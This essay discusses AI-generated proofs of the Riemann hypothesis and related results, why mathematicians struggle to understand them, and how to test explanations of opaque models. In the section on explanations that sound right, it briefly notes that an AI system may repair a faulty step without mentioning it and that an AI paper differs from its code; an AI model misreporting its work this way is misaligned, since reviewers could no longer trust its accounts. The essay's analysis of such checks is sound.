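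Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, has explained one part of the proof in six pages. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes her note of 2 December, which she wrote with help from ChatGPT. Holtz samples a weighted sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She gives the sample at j⁴ a weight of 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so that each sample stands for the numbers in between. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, a zero in the wrong place would make the total swing above a certain bound, so the hypothesis follows if the total stays below it. Holtz proves this implication but relies on the Lean proof for the bound itself, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

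Slijepčević says that mathematicians now understand the key elements of the proof well, and that one of them could check all of it by reading it, though this would probably take several years. That is a great improvement on a file nobody could read. He doesn't think it is enough, and hopes for a "Proof from the Book", mathematicians' term for a proof so elegant that it shows why the theorem is true. Several elegant but incomplete proofs of the hypothesis already exist, and he suggests that an idea from the machine's proof might complete one of them.

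### When a short explanation exists

OpenAI's proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" suggests how much shorter an explanation can be than a proof. The zeros of the zeta function that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a margin at the edge that narrowed higher up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, according to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*. For the number of primes up to 10²⁴, this limits the error in the best standard estimate to roughly 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹².

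In Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University calls OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written, but within weeks he had reduced the argument of the 49-page paper to half a page. The difference in length overstates how much simpler his version is, because it leaves out a great deal that specialists can supply themselves. It does show that the paper contained few ideas that were new to them.

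According to Superinteressante, shortening a proof requires understanding it. Sernau's version is a counterexample, at least if the understanding has to be a person's, but removing repetition can shorten a proof only so much. Suppose two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person can instead notice that each domino covers one black square and one white one, while the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Nobody would find this argument by trimming the computer's search, because the search doesn't involve colour.

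A theorem may have no short proof. In ordinary arithmetic, for any formula f that a computer can calculate, some provable statement n symbols long has no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every text of up to f(n) symbols, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this.

A stronger assumption can sometimes make a proof short enough to read, as Kurt Gödel pointed out the same year. Consider the statement "this statement has no proof in arithmetic of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had such a proof, it would be false, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Anyone who assumes that arithmetic proves no falsehoods can therefore show in a few lines that the statement is true. But arithmetic cannot prove that assumption about itself, and without the assumption the shortest proof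 is too long to write down.

Logicians built that example deliberately, but there may be natural ones. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They showed by computer that one can colour the numbers up to 7,824 red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible up to 7,825. The proof was 200 terabytes long. There may be no reason why the limit is 7,825 except that every colouring fails. The Riemann proof seems to be different, since its length fell by more than 99% in five days.

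Besides the obstacle of length, a good explanation may need concepts that nobody has yet. Carter thinks scientists may come to spend their time trying to understand what AI systems have found.

### What people lose while they wait

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston discussed the quarrel over the four-colour theorem. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth, and that mathematicians wanted to understand it. Early in his own career he had proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He published them in a dense style that assumed a background few readers had. Within a few years most people had left the field, although the theorems were correct and plenty of good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort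 into teaching his way of thinking, and others built on it. This account is only one man's recollection.

Someone who spends months on a problem learns which approaches fail and which steps matter, and some of this knowledge gets into the finished paper. Terence Tao calls the knowledge surrounding a proof its penumbra. A machine's proof can pass every check without it. Superinteressante reports that Tao divided mathematical work into five stages at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and absorbing it into theory and teaching. He thinks that AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot do the others alone.

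Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners made a related complaint in their September 2026 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Understanding AI quotes a March interview in which Tao explained why the proxy used to work. Mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that proving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In the past, whoever solved such a problem had to learn the new mathematics and could pass it on. Alpöge released his proof before he had fully learned it, which Brian Conrad called "frankly completely outrageous", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest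 Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Until someone understands a proof, mathematicians can use the theorem but not the method. Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, tried in August to read a paper by Claude on a related problem and gave up after two hours. He could tell that it contained something of substance but couldn't work out what.

People are also more likely to misapply a result they do not understand. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, includes knowing when a theory breaks among the abilities that scientists could lose. For example, the formula for the load at which a column buckles does not work for stocky columns. For a steel column 40 times as long as its radius of gyration (a standard measure of its thickness), the formula gives a stress of about 1,230 megapascals, nearly five times the stress at which ordinary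 structural steel yields. Anyone who knows the derivation can see that the formula fails here because it assumes that the steel springs back when the load comes off, whereas a column this stocky is crushed long before it buckles. Mathematicians have some protection against such mistakes, because Lean rejects any use of a theorem whose conditions do not hold. An empirical theory has no such protection unless somebody knows its conditions and has written them down.

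It is hard to judge the importance of a proof nobody has read. Mathematicians could tell at once that the theorem mattered, but not whether its proof contained a new idea or a very large number of known ones. The Zagreb team found that key steps use results of two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić. The code did not attribute these results to them, so nobody could credit them until somebody had read the proof.

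### Using a result without understanding it

Others think that truth and usefulness are enough. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician and long-standing advocate of computer proof, predicted in 1993 that his colleagues would eventually put a price on certainty and often settle for knowing that a conjecture was almost certainly true. People who share this view can point out that mathematicians are already using the Riemann hypothesis. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cites Alpöge's theorems by their names in the Lean code, as another paper might cite a page number.

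The result settles some old questions with no further work. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev conjectured that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 outweigh those that leave 1, if smaller primes are given more weight in a certain way. Neroli (2026), in *On the Fujii conjectures*, recalls that G. H. Hardy, John Littlewood and Edmund Landau proved this equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for one particular function. Alpöge's generalised proof covers that function, so we can conclude that Chebyshev was right without knowing how the proof works.

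The generalised hypothesis also removes chance from the test for primes that philosophers have debated. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the test can use a fixed list of numbers instead of 50 chosen at random. Eric Bach later proved that, to test a number n, the list need only go up to 2(ln n)². For a number with 300 digits, that is about 950,000 short calculations, which a computer can do in minutes. Now that the hypothesis is a theorem, this test can prove that a number is prime, as other methods already could.

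Even the loss of reusable ideas may be temporary. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom Math said it had extended his method to another family of functions. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but relies on three assumptions taken from the literature, which someone still has to check against the published theorems. Ideas can evidently spread before many people understand them, if machines do much of the work.

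The argument for not waiting seems right for anyone who wants to use the theorem, but it is weaker as an account of the proof's value. In Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026), Radziwiłł says that, in a sense, the great majority of the consequences of the full hypothesis already followed from the quasi-Riemann result in October. If so, most of what the November proof could add was an explanation, which it lacked. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

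### Understanding an opaque model

Empirical scientists have also accepted formulas before they could explain them. In 1885 Johann Balmer published a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits: 364.5 nanometres times n²/(n² − 4), where n is 3, 4, 5 and so on. For n = 3 it gives 656 nanometres, the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Balmer found the formula by fitting numbers to measured wavelengths, and physicists used it for 28 years before Niels Bohr explained it with a model of the atom.

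The Eureqa program, released in 2009 by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University, produces formulas in much the same way. It starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit the data best, and varies and recombines them over many generations. It recovered known laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. In a 2010 episode of the radio programme *Radiolab*, the biologist Gürol Süel described using it on data from bacterial cells. It reportedly found an equation that matched the cells' behaviour, but he and his colleagues could not say why it worked and did not think they could publish it without an explanation. Outsiders cannot judge how good the equation was from an interview alone. If it predicted new measurements, a journal could have published it as an unexplained regularity, as one did with Balmer's formula.

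Eureqa favours short formulas, so the biologists could presumably read every term in theirs, but they lacked evidence about what the terms stood for in a cell. This fits the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main limit on how much scientists can learn from a model is "link uncertainty", rather than the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent.

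Sullivan compares neural networks that are about equally opaque. In a 2017 study, one recognised skin cancers in photographs about as well as dermatologists did. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that the look of a mole is related to whether it is malignant, so the network can add to what they understand. Another guessed from photographs whether people were gay or straight. Its developers suggested that it had detected facial features shaped by hormones before birth. But the evidence linking such features to sexual orientation is poor, and critics thought the network might be picking up glasses, beards and camera angles.

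The skin network also provides an objection. Members of the team that built it later noticed that it was more likely to call a mole cancerous if there was a ruler in the picture, presumably because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. The link between appearance and cancer was as well supported as ever, but nobody could see how far the network relied on it. More generally, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim for a weak sense of understanding, but argue that people who want to explain a phenomenon with a model need to understand the model too.

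In the superconductor example, the two difficulties are hard to separate. Laboratories don't know what to measure to find evidence connecting the theory's terms to something in a material, because nobody knows what the terms mean.

### Explanations that sound right

People who explain a result afterwards already know the conclusion, so they can easily write an explanation that sounds right but is wrong. A prose translation of the Riemann proof might read well and still contain a step that the code does not justify, just as OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations differs from its code. One test is to have somebody who has never seen the original code turn the prose back into Lean. They would have to record every repair, because an AI system may correct a faulty step without mentioning it.

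An overview in 15 steps is too vague for this, but a reader can check whether its argument would also prove something false. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but also has zeros off the critical line. An explanation of the Riemann hypothesis that used only that symmetry would apply equally to their function, for which the conclusion is false. A good explanation has to use a property that their function lacks.

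Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. The team replaced the networks' learned weights with random numbers and made the maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have been showing what the networks had learned. They mostly traced the outlines of objects, which a person would expect a sensible network to use.

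Suppose an AI system reduces the superconductor theory to two pages, in which the transition temperature depends on the spacing between layers of copper and oxygen. If this is how the program works, chemists who have read the two pages should be able to predict its answers for new compounds, including some that look surprising. To find out whether superconductors also work this way, a laboratory would have to change the spacing, keep everything else as constant as possible, and measure the transition temperature.

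Reviewers could also test the explainer by asking it to explain a mixture of real and invented results, without telling it which were which. If it wrote a convincing explanation for 90% of the real results and 80% of the invented ones, a convincing explanation would multiply the odds that a result was real by only 90/80, or about 1.1.
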